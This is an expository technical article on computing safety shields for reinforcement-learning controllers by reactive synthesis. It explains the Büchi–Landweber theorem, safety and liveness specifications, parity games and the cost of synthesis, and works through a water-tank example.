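# Shielding learned controllers with reactive synthesis: what the Büchi–Landweber theorem guarantees and when the guarantee fails

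## Learned controllers, traces and safety specifications

A shield is a finite-state machine that checks each action a learned controller proposes and blocks or replaces any that could lead to a violation of a safety specification, such as "the drone never hits a building". Engineers compute shields by reactive synthesis, which builds controllers automatically from logical descriptions of what they must do. Reactive synthesis is based on the Büchi–Landweber theorem of 1969, which states that an algorithm can decide whether a suitable controller exists and, if one does, construct it with finite memory. Synthesis therefore provides a proof that the shield meets its specification, whereas training normally provides no such proof for the learned controller.

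### The training loop and what it leaves open

In reinforcement learning, a controller improves by trial and error. At each time step, it receives an observation of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The policy is the map from observations to actions. It is usually a neural network, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights to increase the reward.

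The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which brought shields to reinforcement learning, defines an MDP by a finite set of states S, an initial state, a finite set of actions A, a transition function and a reward function. For each state and action, the transition function gives the probability of every possible next state. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system reached that state.

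Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return of a run is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expected return is the average over runs, so no finite penalty for collisions is enough to rule them out. A shortcut that adds reward still raises the average if it causes collisions rarely enough. Suppose a delivery drone can take a shortcut that adds 1 unit of reward per flight but ends in a collision once in 2,000 flights. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000, the shortcut loses an average of 0.5 per flight to collisions, so the policy with the highest expected return takes it. Raising the penalty to 10,000 increases that loss to 5, and the policy no longer takes this shortcut. But it would still take another that adds the same reward and ends in a collision once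 in 20,000 flights.

In their survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) sort the remedies into shaping the reward, adding a separate cost with a limit on it, and blocking unsafe actions at run time. The drone's designer tried shaping. A cost limit has much the same weakness, because it usually applies to the average. If each collision has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.001 per flight, a drone that crashes once in 2,000 flights averages only half the limit. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this "expectation myopia" in *SteinGate*.

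During training, a policy often learns that an action is dangerous by trying it. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms with cost limits respect the limit only once they have converged. Their own method keeps to the limit in every training episode with high probability, though the limit is still on expected cost. Testing the finished policy can miss rare failures. A drone that crashes on 3 flights in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of completing 10,000 test flights without a crash.

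A shield is supposed to provide a guarantee about every run. Stating that guarantee exactly requires a definition of a run and a language for specifying which runs are good and which are bad.

### Traces and temporal logic

A trace is the infinite sequence of observations and actions that a run of the system produces. It is infinite because most controllers have no fixed stopping time. A run that stops also fits the definition if we repeat its last state forever.

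A system's real state usually contains far more information than a safety specification needs. In the hot-water tank example that Alshiekh and colleagues use, the water level can take any value up to 100 litres, but the specification needs only three labels: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99, and above 99. The labelling function, which they call an observer function, maps real states to a finite set of labels. It turns a trace into a sequence of label-action pairs. The shield receives only this sequence, so if the labelling function gives a nearly full tank the wrong label, the shield acts on an incorrect record of what happened.

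Most of the literature specifies acceptable traces in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about time to "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Four of these time operators are enough here.

| Formula | Holds at a step when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X p ("next") | p holds at the following step | X closed: the valve is closed one step from now |
| G p ("always") | p holds at this step and every later one | G (level < 100): the tank never overflows |
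| F p ("eventually") | p holds at this step or some later one | F charged: the robot recharges sooner or later |
| p U q ("until") | q holds at this step or some later one, and p holds at every step before that | locked U docked: the lift door stays locked until the lift docks |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first step. Operators nest, so G F charged means that the robot recharges again and again, without end. The tank has a rule meant to spare its valve from wear: once opened, the valve stays open for at least three seconds. With one step per second, Alshiekh and colleagues write it as

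G ((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)).

The formula requires that whenever the valve is closed at one step and open at the next, it must also be open at the two steps after that, which makes three open steps in a row. The G in front applies this requirement to every step of the trace.

Every LTL formula picks out an omega-regular set of traces, meaning a set that a finite automaton can recognise. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace one step at a time and changes state according to what it reads. Because the trace has no end, acceptance cannot depend on the state the automaton finishes in. The usual rule, named after the logician Julius Richard Büchi, is that the run must pass through certain marked states infinitely often. For "every request is eventually answered", two states are enough, a marked one for "nothing is waiting" and an unmarked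 one for "a request is waiting". A trace satisfies this property if the automaton keeps returning to the marked state.

Finite automata cannot check some sensible rules. "The robot never delivers more parcels than it has picked up" requires a count with no upper bound, which no finite automaton can keep. If the robot can carry at most ten parcels, an automaton can check the rule with eleven counting states and an error state.

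### Safety and liveness

The valve rule and the request rule are both omega-regular, but traces violate them in different ways. Once the valve closes too early, nothing that happens later can repair the trace. An unanswered request never reaches such a point, because the answer might still come.

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) turned this difference into the definitions the field still uses. A finite initial part of a trace is a bad prefix if every infinite continuation of it violates the specification. A specification is a safety specification if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. A liveness specification has no bad prefixes, so every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it. In *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, Kupferman and Vardi (2010) give a small example of safety, the set containing only the sequences 000… and 111…. Any other sequence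 of zeros and ones contains both digits, and any prefix that contains both is a bad prefix.

"Every request is eventually answered" is a liveness property because every finite history can be extended to a trace that satisfies it. However many requests are outstanding, one answer followed by an endless stretch with no requests is enough, so no finite history is a bad prefix.

If the rule has a deadline, so that every request must get an answer within five steps, it is a safety specification, because every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. Such a trace contains a request at some step i with no answer at any step from i to i + 5. No continuation can add an answer to those steps, so the part of the trace up to and including step i + 5 is a bad prefix. The same conclusion follows from the form of the formula, G (request → (answer ∨ X answer ∨ … ∨ XXXXX answer)). Kupferman and Vardi cite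 a result that a formula is safety if its only temporal operators are G and X and "not" appears only directly in front of basic statements. This formula can be rewritten that way.

Adding a deadline to a requirement about the indefinite future lets a machine detect a violation when it happens. Koenighofer and colleagues therefore count "the drone must reach its target within 30 minutes" as a safety property, although it sounds like a goal. The deadline also makes the rule stricter, since an answer at the sixth step satisfies the original rule but violates the version with the deadline.

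Some specifications are neither safety nor liveness. "The door stays locked until the lift docks" combines a safety part (the door never unlocks before docking) with a liveness part (the lift eventually docks). Alpern and Schneider proved that every set of traces is the intersection of a safety specification and a liveness specification.

A specification, as defined here, cannot express a limit on average cost across traces. It applies to each trace separately, and no single trace can violate such a limit. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) makes a similar point about computer security. Whether a program leaks the value of one variable through another depends on what happens across its possible executions, so a monitor that observes only the current execution cannot enforce exactly the policy that forbids such leaks.

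### The valve rule as an automaton

For a safety specification, the automaton accepts an infinite trace if it never leaves a given set of safe states. The automaton is also deterministic, meaning its current state and the next symbol determine the next state.

The automaton for the valve rule has five states: Closed, Open-1, Open-2, Open-3 and Error. Assume that the valve is closed before the run begins, so the automaton starts in Closed. It stays there until the valve opens. The first open step moves it to Open-1, the second to Open-2 and the third to Open-3, where it stays while the valve remains open. If the valve closes when the automaton is in Open-3, the automaton returns to Closed. If the valve closes when the automaton is in Open-1 or Open-2, the automaton moves to Error and stays there.

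On the trace closed, open, open, open, closed, and then closed for ever, the automaton moves through the states Closed, Open-1, Open-2, Open-3 and Closed, and then stays in Closed. It never reaches Error, so the trace is good. On the steps closed, open, open, closed, it moves through Closed, Open-1, Open-2 and Error. Those four steps are a bad prefix, so the trace is bad whatever the valve does afterwards. Some papers instead make Error the accepting state, so that the automaton accepts exactly the bad prefixes. *RECREG* (2026), which presents a recent method for shielding, uses this convention.

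The states Open-1 and Open-2 record earlier events. The rule allows both valve positions and forbids only a certain order of events, so the valve's current position isn't enough to enforce it. Tracking the automaton's state along with the valve's reduces the rule to "never enter Error". This reduction works for every safety specification with a finite automaton, which is a large part of why shields concentrate on safety.

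An automaton of this type detects a violation only when it occurs. That is nearly enough for the valve alone, since a shield need only block the controller from closing the valve in Open-1 and Open-2. If the specification also forbids the tank from overflowing, the shield has to anticipate violations, because opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow and can therefore lead to an overflow later. The shield does this using the solution to a game between the controller and its environment, computed in advance.

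### Where shields came from

Shields descend from runtime enforcement, in which a mechanism monitors a running program and intervenes before the program breaks a rule. Schneider proved that mechanisms that intervene by terminating the program can enforce only safety properties. One of his automata has two states and forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. Later enforcers could also suppress or insert actions, or delay them until they were sure to be harmless. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) sketches this history. Control engineers had meanwhile developed supervisory control, which computes a controller that keeps a system driven by discrete events within a specification. Supervisory control has much in common with reactive synthesis, although the two communities worked largely apart. *Supervisory control and reactive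 synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2017) formally connects the two.

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues introduced the shield proper in *Shield Synthesis* (2015), for reactive hardware. A circuit that must produce an output at every clock tick can neither halt nor wait, so their shield corrects a wrong output within the same step, without knowing future inputs. In their example, the shield enforces a few rules on a traffic-light controller too complex to verify, including that the highway and the farm road never both have a green light. They also required the shield to change outputs only when necessary, and as little as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues, including Bloem and Könighofer, applied the idea to reinforcement learning in a 2017 preprint, published at the AAAI conference in 2018. Their shield either gives the policy a list of allowed actions (a pre-shield) or corrects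 the action the policy has chosen (a post-shield). By 2026, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* had reduced the procedure, for a family of small grid worlds, to three steps in an ordinary Python training script.

Moving from hardware to learning agents introduced an assumption that the traffic-light shield did not need. That shield sets the lights itself, so it can keep its rules whatever inputs arrive. A shield on a car cannot set the car's position, so it needs an environment model to determine whether braking now will stop the car short of a cliff. The model is a finite abstraction of which observations may follow which actions, and the shield's proof covers only worlds that behave as the model allows. This section examines what the proof establishes about the traces of a shielded policy, and which premises about the world, the sensors and the policy must be true for it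 to apply.

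## The Büchi–Landweber theorem and its premises

In 1957, at Cornell University, the logician Alonzo Church raised the question of whether any controller can meet a given specification. He asked for a procedure that takes a requirement on a circuit, written in a formal logic, and either produces a circuit that meets it or establishes "that there is no such circuit" (quoted in Thomas, *Optimizing Winning Strategies in Regular Infinite Games*, 2008). The circuit reads one input symbol at each time step and must emit an output symbol in the same step. The requirement concerns the entire infinite input and output, but the circuit must respond to each input without knowing the inputs that follow.

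Robert McNaughton noticed that this is a two-player game. Büchi and Landweber solved it in *Solving Sequential Conditions by Finite State Strategies*, a 1967 technical report that appeared in a journal in 1969. At each step t = 0, 1, 2, … the environment picks an input and the system then picks an output, each from a finite set. The system wins if the resulting infinite trace satisfies the specification, and otherwise the environment wins. A strategy for the system is a rule that determines each output from the inputs so far, and it is a winning strategy if the system wins against every input sequence.

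Rabinovich, in *Synthesis of Finite-state and Definable Winning Strategies* (2009), states the theorem in four parts. For every omega-regular specification:

- One of the two players has a winning strategy (determinacy).
- An algorithm can decide which player that is (decidability).
- The winner has a winning strategy that a machine with finitely many states can carry out (finite memory).
- An algorithm can construct such a machine (synthesis).

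If the system has a winning strategy, the specification is realizable. If the environment has one, that strategy is called a counterstrategy, and it forces a violation against every controller.

A strategy has finite memory if a finite machine can carry it out. Two input histories are equivalent for a strategy if, whatever inputs follow, the strategy produces the same outputs after both. A finite machine can carry out the strategy exactly when the histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and the machine's state then records the class of the current history.

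Büchi and Landweber called the finite-memory part of their theorem "a new kind of result in game theory", and it does not follow from determinacy. Rabinovich studied games that continue past the first infinite sequence of rounds into a second, a third and so on. Determinacy and decidability hold for every countable length. But from the ordinal length ω^ω onwards, there are specifications for which one player has a winning strategy but none that a finite machine could carry out.

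For ordinary games, the finite-memory part of the theorem already yields a crude algorithm, which Büchi and Landweber give. It lists every finite machine for the system and for the environment, smallest first, and checks whether each one wins. An earlier result of Büchi's makes that check possible. Because one player has a finite winning machine, the search must eventually find one. If winning could require infinite memory, the search might run forever.

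### Who moves first

A small specification from Thomas shows that the order of moves matters. He states it for bits, but it can be read as a pedestrian crossing, where the input is whether a pedestrian is waiting and the output is the light for cars. Cars must get red whenever a pedestrian is waiting, and they must never get green twice in a row. If there are infinitely many steps at which no pedestrian is waiting, cars must get green infinitely often.

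A controller that sees the crossing before it sets the light can win with two states. It shows green if nobody is waiting and the last light was red, and red otherwise. If the controller has to set the light before it learns whether a pedestrian is waiting at that step, the environment wins under the same formula. It can answer every green light with a pedestrian and every red light with an empty crossing. One green light then breaks the rule about waiting pedestrians, and a controller that never shows green breaks the rule about empty crossings.

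Papers differ on who moves first. In the 1967 report, the player who wants the specification to hold moves second, while in Rabinovich's version that player moves first. Using a formula from one paper with a tool built on the other convention can therefore give the wrong answer about realizability. A reinforcement learning policy acts after receiving an observation, so it corresponds to the player who moves second in the 1967 report. If its sensor readings arrive a step late, it loses the advantage of moving second. Büchi and Landweber point out that their algorithm also decides realizability for a controller whose inputs arrive any fixed number of steps late.

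The order of moves also explains why the two players cannot both have winning strategies. If they did, the environment's strategy would give the input at each step and the system's strategy would then give the output, producing a single trace that both satisfied and violated the specification. This argument works only because the environment's input never depends on the system's output in the same step. If the system's rule were "copy the current input" and the environment's rule were "do the opposite of the current output", no trace would fit both.

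### A safety specification that no controller can meet

For single-bit inputs and outputs, the specification "the output now equals the input at the next step", or G (out ↔ X in) in LTL, is a safety specification because any violation shows one step after the wrong output. Every input sequence has an output sequence that satisfies it, which is the input shifted one step earlier. But no controller can guarantee it, because the environment can wait for each output and then send the opposite bit.

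The theorem guarantees that the environment can do this with a finite machine, and here two states are enough. The machine starts in state B.

| State | Input that the environment sends | Next state if the system outputs 0 | Next state if the system outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (last output was 0) | 1 | A | B |
| B (last output was 1, or play has just begun) | 0 | A | B |

At step 0 the environment sends 0. If the system answers 0, the environment moves to A and sends 1. If the system answers 1, the environment stays in B and sends 0. Either way, the input at step 1 differs from the output at step 0, so every controller violates the specification by the second input.

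A specification can have a good output for every input even though no controller can produce those outputs. For example, a door might have to be open now exactly if somebody arrives in the next second. An engineer with a log of past arrivals can work out the correct door position for every second, but a controller has to choose the position before it knows whether somebody will arrive. In practice, this means a log can show that a safe response existed on each occasion without showing that any controller could have chosen it in time.

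In this example, if the controller could delay each output by one step, until it had seen the next input, it would only have to copy that input. Thomas cites a 1971 result by Landweber and Frederick Hosch that an algorithm can decide whether a finite machine with some bounded delay can meet a specification. A circuit that translates a stream of data may be able to wait like this, but a car approaching a cliff cannot, because doing nothing for a step is also an action.

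### What follows for a neural policy

Büchi and Landweber allow a strategy to be any function from input histories to outputs, including functions that no computer can calculate. A neural policy with a fixed random seed is such a function. So if a specification is unrealizable, no such policy can guarantee it, however large the network or long its memory. The two-state counterstrategy in the table defeats every such policy.

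Choosing actions at random does not help the policy either, because the environment responds after seeing the action taken. Whatever the random choices, some deterministic controller could have produced the same play, and the counterstrategy wins against every deterministic controller. The violation is therefore certain. Randomness is useful against an opponent that has to commit in advance. If the environment in the example had to fix all its inputs before play began, a policy that guessed at random would be right half the time at each step, but its chance of making no mistake in n steps would still be only 1 in 2ⁿ.

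As a corollary, Büchi and Landweber also show that if a specification is realizable, meaning some strategy meets it, then a finite-state machine can meet it. A designer who wants only to satisfy an omega-regular specification against every allowed environment therefore never needs a neural network. The reason to train one is to optimize a reward, which is not part of the theorem. For example, synthesis might produce a machine that keeps a delivery drone safe by never letting it take off, even though the drone then makes no deliveries.

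Real environments rarely play a counterstrategy. A network that controls the door might learn that people who walk towards it usually arrive a second later, and it might meet the specification in every test. This does not contradict the theorem, because "unrealizable" refers to an environment model in which any input can follow any other, and the network relies on a regularity that this model leaves out. If the designer adds the regularity to the model (with "somebody is walking towards the door" as one of the labels), the specification may become realizable. If it does, a finite machine can meet it too, but the proof for the machine holds only as long as people who walk towards the door do arrive.

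### How the proof builds the machine

The 1967 proof constructs the winning machines directly, by an intricate induction over chains of state sets. Thomas follows the modern proof, which turns the formula into an automaton, the automaton into a game on a graph, and that game into a simpler one whose winner needs no memory.

The automaton has to be deterministic. A nondeterministic automaton can guess, and it accepts a trace if some sequence of guesses gives an accepting run. For the specification "from some step on, there are only ones", it can guess when the last zero has passed and then check that no more zeros arrive. This does not work in a game, because whether the guess is right depends on moves the players have not made yet.

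A deterministic automaton cannot recognise this specification using the acceptance rule from the first section, under which a run must pass through marked states infinitely often. An automaton that did would have to reach a marked state after enough ones, whatever it had read before. The input could therefore be ones until the automaton reaches a marked state, then a zero, then ones until it reaches a marked state again, and so on. The automaton would accept this input, although it contains infinitely many zeros.

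A Muller automaton has a more flexible rule, based on a list of sets of states. It accepts a trace if the set of states it visits infinitely often is on the list. In Thomas's example, the automaton enters state q₀ after reading a zero and state q₁ after reading a one. If the list contains only {q₁}, the automaton accepts exactly the sequences that contain only ones from some point on. If the list contains {q₁} and {q₀, q₁}, it accepts the sequences with infinitely many ones.

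McNaughton showed in 1966 how to convert every nondeterministic automaton on infinite sequences into an equivalent deterministic Muller automaton. Büchi and Landweber called this result the "fundamental lemma" of the subject. Together with Büchi's earlier translation of formulas into nondeterministic automata, the result gives a deterministic automaton for every omega-regular specification.

The game graph comes from splitting each transition of this automaton in two, so that the environment first chooses the input and the system then chooses the output. A play is an infinite walk through the graph, and the system wins if the states the play visits infinitely often form one of the listed sets.

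### A game that needs one bit of memory

To win such a game, the system may need to remember more than its current position. Suppose a robot stands in a hall, H, with a charger, C, on one side and a depot, D, on the other. From the hall it can go to either place, and from either place it must return to the hall. The specification requires it to visit both the charger and the depot infinitely often, so the only listed set is {H, C, D}. If the robot's choice depends only on where it is, it makes the same choice every time it stands in the hall and never visits the other place. One bit of memory is enough for the robot to record which place it visited last and go to the other one next.

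A robot without memory could also toss a coin in the hall and would then visit both places infinitely often with probability 1. But the trace in which every toss sends it to the charger remains possible. The theorem's guarantee covers every trace, so the robot needs the memory bit to meet it.

The general construction finds the bit by keeping a latest appearance record, a list of all the states in order of how recently the play visited them. When the play visits a state, that state moves from its old position, h, to the front of the list. The visit is given a number called a colour, which is 2h if the first h entries of the list form one of the winning sets and 2h − 1 otherwise. If the robot starts in the hall with the record H C D, alternating between the two places gives the following.

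| Robot visits | Record afterwards | Old position h | First h entries | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C H D | 2 | C, H | 3 |
| H | H C D | 2 | H, C | 3 |
| D | D H C | 3 | D, H, C | 6 |
| H | H D C | 2 | H, D | 3 |
| C | C H D | 3 | C, H, D | 6 |

The highest colour that occurs infinitely often is 6, which is even, so the robot wins. If the robot visited only the charger, every move would take a state from position 2, and the only colour would be 3.

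This works for any winning sets. The states that the play visits only finitely often eventually stay at the back of the record, and those it visits infinitely often fill the front positions. The play must revisit the state in the last of these front positions, so the highest h that recurs infinitely often is that position. Each time this h occurs from then on, the first h entries are exactly the states that the play visits infinitely often. The system wins if and only if the highest colour that occurs infinitely often is even. A game with this winning condition is a parity game.

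Allen Emerson and Charanjit Jutla, and independently Andrzej Mostowski, proved in 1991 that the winner of a parity game needs no memory. Within the region where a player can win, they can do so by making the same choice each time play returns to a given position. The proof is by induction on the size of the game. When the highest colour, d, is even, removing every position from which the system can force a visit to d leaves a smaller game, which the induction hypothesis solves.

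If the environment wins nowhere in that smaller game, the system wins everywhere in the full one. It heads for colour d from the positions set aside and uses its winning strategy for the smaller game elsewhere. Play then either reaches colour d infinitely often or eventually stays in the smaller game, and the system wins in both cases. If the environment wins somewhere in the smaller game, it also wins there in the full game, because the system has no move from there into the positions set aside. One can then remove that region, along with every position from which the environment can force play into it, and repeat the argument on what is left. If d is odd, the players swap roles.

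In the robot's parity game, a position consists of a place and a record. In the hall, the record is either H C D or H D C, and the memoryless strategy is to go to the last place in the record. The one bit of memory stores which of these two records is current. In general, the finished controller reads an input, updates the automaton's state and the record, and emits the output that the memoryless strategy prescribes for that position.

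The record can be large because a list of n states has n! possible orders. Thomas notes that some games on graphs of size proportional to n require n! memory states. His example comes from Stefan Dziembowski, Marcin Jurdziński and Igor Walukiewicz. One player keeps choosing letters and the other answers with numbers, and the highest number chosen infinitely often must equal the number of letters chosen infinitely often. For four letters, n! is 24, and for ten it is more than 3.6 million.

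### What safety specifications need from the theorem

A shield for a safety specification needs very little of this construction. The shield wins a safety game if play never reaches an error state, regardless of which states occur infinitely often, so Muller's rule, the appearance record and the parity game are unnecessary.

Determinacy is also much easier to prove. David Gale and Frank Stewart showed in 1953 that one player has a winning strategy in every game where one side can win only by a violation that shows after finitely many moves. Mathematicians call these games closed for the player who has to avoid the violation. On a finite graph, the proof is short. Suppose we mark every state from which the environment can force play into the error state. In an unmarked state where the system moves, at least one choice leads to an unmarked state, because otherwise the state would be marked.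 In an unmarked state where the environment moves, every choice leads to an unmarked state for the same reason. So the system can stay among the unmarked states forever with one fixed choice per state. An algorithm can find the marked states in time proportional to the number of edges.

The strategy is memoryless with respect to the game graph, not the physical system. A controller that follows the valve rule must still track how long the valve has been open, which it does through the automaton's states. Thomas distinguishes two sources of memory in a synthesised controller: the automaton that goes into the game graph, and any additional memory the winning strategy needs. In a safety game the winning strategy needs no additional memory, so a safety shield needs no more memory than its specification automaton and environment model require.

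Safety shields therefore mainly use Büchi and Landweber's formulation of the problem. The environment may do anything the model allows, and synthesis must decide whether the specification is realizable and, if it is, produce a machine with a proof of correctness. Shields need the harder parts of the theorem only when the specification contains liveness.

### Where the premises fail

The theorem applies to games with finitely many inputs and outputs, a specification that a finite automaton can recognise, players who see every earlier move, a single controller, and rules that stay fixed during play. Researchers have dropped most of these conditions one at a time, with widely varying results.

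The theorem sometimes extends to games with infinitely many inputs and outputs. In *Solving Infinite Games in the Baire Space*, Brütsch and Thomas (2022) let the players choose any natural numbers and specify the winner with automata that can store one number and add one to it. The theorem still holds for these games, with machines of the same type in place of finite ones. But if the automata can also add numbers together, no algorithm can decide even whether a given automaton accepts anything, because such automata can simulate a general-purpose computer with two counters.

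Without a finite automaton for the specification, even determinacy can fail. Using the axiom of choice, one can construct a game in which neither player has a winning strategy. Engineers would not write such a specification, and Donald Martin proved in 1975 that all Borel games, a very large class, are determined. Losing decidability matters more in practice. Büchi and Landweber thought it unlikely that a method could determine which player wins when the specification is defined by an arbitrary program.

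Full observation matters less for decidability. Synthesis remains decidable when a single controller sees only part of the state, although the machine may have to track every state the system could be in.

Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1990 that no algorithm can decide realizability for two controllers that each receive their own inputs from the environment and cannot communicate. Their proof encodes the computation of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The environment can signal either controller to output successive configurations of the machine, and the specification compares the two outputs whenever the signals coincide or are one step apart. Neither controller receives the other's signals, so both can be sure of meeting the specification only by outputting the true computation. Deciding realizability would then require deciding whether that computation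 ever halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in general.

If two delivery drones share an airspace and each drone's shield reads only that drone's sensors, no general procedure can determine whether a suitable pair of shields exists. The designer can give both shields the same information, so that they act as one controller, or divide the airspace so that each drone has a specification it can meet alone. Dividing the airspace may fail even when a suitable pair of shields exists.

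The condition that the rules stay fixed has no comparable replacement. If the designer knows the probabilities of the environment's moves, the game becomes a stochastic game, and the question changes from who wins to how likely the system is to win. But if the environment makes a move that the model excludes, the algorithm has solved a different game from the one being played. For example, a shield for the car near the cliff might assume that braking always takes two steps, when on ice it takes four. The shield's strategy still wins the original game, but this does not guarantee that it will keep the car from going over the cliff on ice.

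### The cost of synthesis

Büchi and Landweber doubted that their algorithms would be useful for designing circuits, since "presently available computing equipment" could not carry out a significant part of them. Computers have improved enormously since 1967, but the worst case is still out of reach. A formula in LTL of length n can require a nondeterministic automaton with about 2ⁿ states, and making that automaton deterministic can add a second exponential. For n = 10, the number 2 to the power 2ⁿ has 309 digits. Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1989 that every algorithm for LTL synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The logic that Büchi and Landweber used is more concise than LTL, and no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds the worst-case running time of synthesis from it.

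These bounds are in terms of the length of the formula. Safety formulas can also produce automata of doubly exponential size, but shield designers often start from an automaton small enough to draw, such as the five-state automaton for the valve rule. Solving the safety game then takes time linear in the size of the game graph. The graph can still be too large, because the number of states in the automaton is multiplied by the number in the environment model.

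For specifications with liveness, the last step is to solve a parity game, a problem whose complexity was open for decades. In 2017 Cristian Calude and colleagues found a quasi-polynomial algorithm. For a game with n states and d colours, its running time grows roughly as n to the power log d, which is far slower growth than an exponential but faster than any polynomial.

A result from another part of game theory closed the remaining gap in November 2026. Parity games translate easily into mean payoff games, in which the players move through a graph collecting payoffs and the sign of the long-run average decides the winner. The translation gives each state of colour k the payoff (−n)ᵏ. On any cycle without repeated states, the highest colour outweighs all the others together, so the average is positive exactly when that colour is even. Mean payoff games are in turn the special case of zero-sum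 stochastic games with perfect information in which there are no chance moves.

In 2016, Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues described it as a long-standing open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists even for that case (*A Convex Programming-based Algorithm for Mean Payoff Stochastic Games with Perfect Information*). Zwick was still refining the analysis of a subexponential method in July 2026 (*Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm*). On 28 November 2026, the mathematician Gil Kalai reported a polynomial-time algorithm for finding optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information (*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*).

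Together with the translation, this implies a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games. It also implies one for parity games with chance moves, because *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (Berthon, Katoen and Zhou, 2025) had already reduced these to a basic type of stochastic game in polynomial time.

The effect on synthesis from LTL is limited. An algorithm that is polynomial in the size of the game still takes doubly exponential time if the game is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and Pnueli and Rosner's lower bound shows that no other method can avoid this. Designers benefit if they already have a game graph of manageable size and want to enforce liveness on it. Safety shields don't benefit, because synthesizing them doesn't require solving a parity game.

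## Computing a shield from a safety game

Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield from two finite automata. One is a specification automaton, like the one for the valve rule. The other is an environment model, which rejects label-action sequences that the real system cannot produce. Together they define a safety game, and its solution gives the actions the policy may take in each situation.

### The tank and its two automata

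The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. While the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. After opening or closing the valve, the controller has to keep the new setting for at least three seconds. The policy's task is to save energy. The designer does not know how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level, so the policy has to learn this relationship.

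The automaton in the first section restricted only closing the valve. The rule here also restricts opening it, so the specification automaton has six valve states: Open-1, Open-2, Open-3, Closed-1, Closed-2 and Closed-3. The number counts the steps since the last change, up to three. Changing the setting in any state other than Open-3 or Closed-3 leads to Error, and so does an empty or overflowing tank.

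In the environment model, the net change in the water level in one second lies between 0 litres (1 in, 1 out) and +2 litres (2 in, none out) with the valve open, and between −1 and 0 litres with it closed. Suppose the shield reads the level rounded down to a whole litre. After a reading of n, the next reading is n, n + 1 or n + 2 if the valve is open, and n − 1 or n if it is closed. A reading of 0 could mean an empty tank, so the safe readings are 1 to 99.

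The three labels that Alshiekh and colleagues list for the specification are coarser than whole litres, although their environment model does track the level in one-litre bands. A shield that received only the three labels would lose track of the water level. Even if it started from a known level, the range of possible levels would widen by one litre for every second with the valve closed and by two for every second with it open, and a reading of "1 to 99" would not narrow it. After 99 seconds the range would no longer fit between 1 and 99, so a violation would be possible whatever the controller had done.

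The model has to be conservative, meaning it must allow every label sequence the real tank can produce. It may also allow sequences the tank never produces. Allowing these extra sequences makes the model easier to write, because the designer needs only bounds on the flows and no probabilities, but the shield then also guards against events that never happen.

### The product game

A position in the game is a pair (q, m), where q is a state of the specification automaton and m a state of the environment model. In each round the environment chooses a label l, the system chooses an action a, and both automata read the pair:

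δ((q, m), l, a) = (δ_S(q, l, a), δ_M(m, l, a)).

Here δ_S and δ_M are the transition functions of the two automata. A position is safe if the specification automaton is not in Error. It is also safe if the labels have already contradicted the environment model, since the system only has to win in environments that the model allows.

For the tank, a position is essentially the last reading and the valve state. Alshiekh and colleagues report a game with 602 states. Their model has 100 one-litre bands, and pairing each band with each of the six valve states gives 600 states. The other two are one error state and one state for everything that contradicts the model.

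The order of moves also matters. In the game as defined, the label comes before the action, so the valve state in the current position determines which readings are possible next. The published diagram of the tank pairs each valve action with the level that follows it, so using it in this game would produce a faulty shield. From level 3, for instance, the environment could choose level 2, which the diagram allows only together with "close". The system could then answer "open" and win, because the diagram treats that combination as impossible. Alechina and Logan avoid this problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields* by letting the agent act first and the environment respond.

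### Solving the game

The winning region is the set of positions from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does. The algorithm starts from the set F of safe positions and repeatedly discards those from which the system might have to leave the set:

W₀ = F

Wᵢ₊₁ = {g ∈ Wᵢ : for every label l there is an action a with δ(g, l, a) ∈ Wᵢ}

Since F is finite, the sets eventually stop shrinking, and the remaining set is the winning region, W. The discarded positions, together with the error positions, are the marked states in the previous section's determinacy proof. The environment can force an error from each discarded position within as many rounds as the algorithm took to discard it.

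In the tank game, W₀ contains 99 × 6 = 594 positions. The first round discards the positions from which the next reading could be unsafe: 98 and 99 in the three open states, where two more litres would fill the tank, and 1 in the three closed states. The second round discards 96 and 97 in Open-1 and Open-2, along with 2 in Closed-1 and Closed-2, because the controller cannot change the valve in time. It discards nothing in Open-3, since the controller can still close the valve at 98 or 99. The third round discards 94 and 95 in Open-1 and 3 in Closed-1. A fourth round changes nothing, so 576 positions remain.

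| Valve state after the last action | Last readings in the winning region | Readings discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Open-1 | 1 to 93 | 94 to 99 |
| Open-2 | 1 to 95 | 96 to 99 |
| Open-3 | 1 to 97 | 98 and 99 |
| Closed-1 | 4 to 99 | 1 to 3 |
| Closed-2 | 3 to 99 | 1 and 2 |
| Closed-3 | 2 to 99 | 1 |

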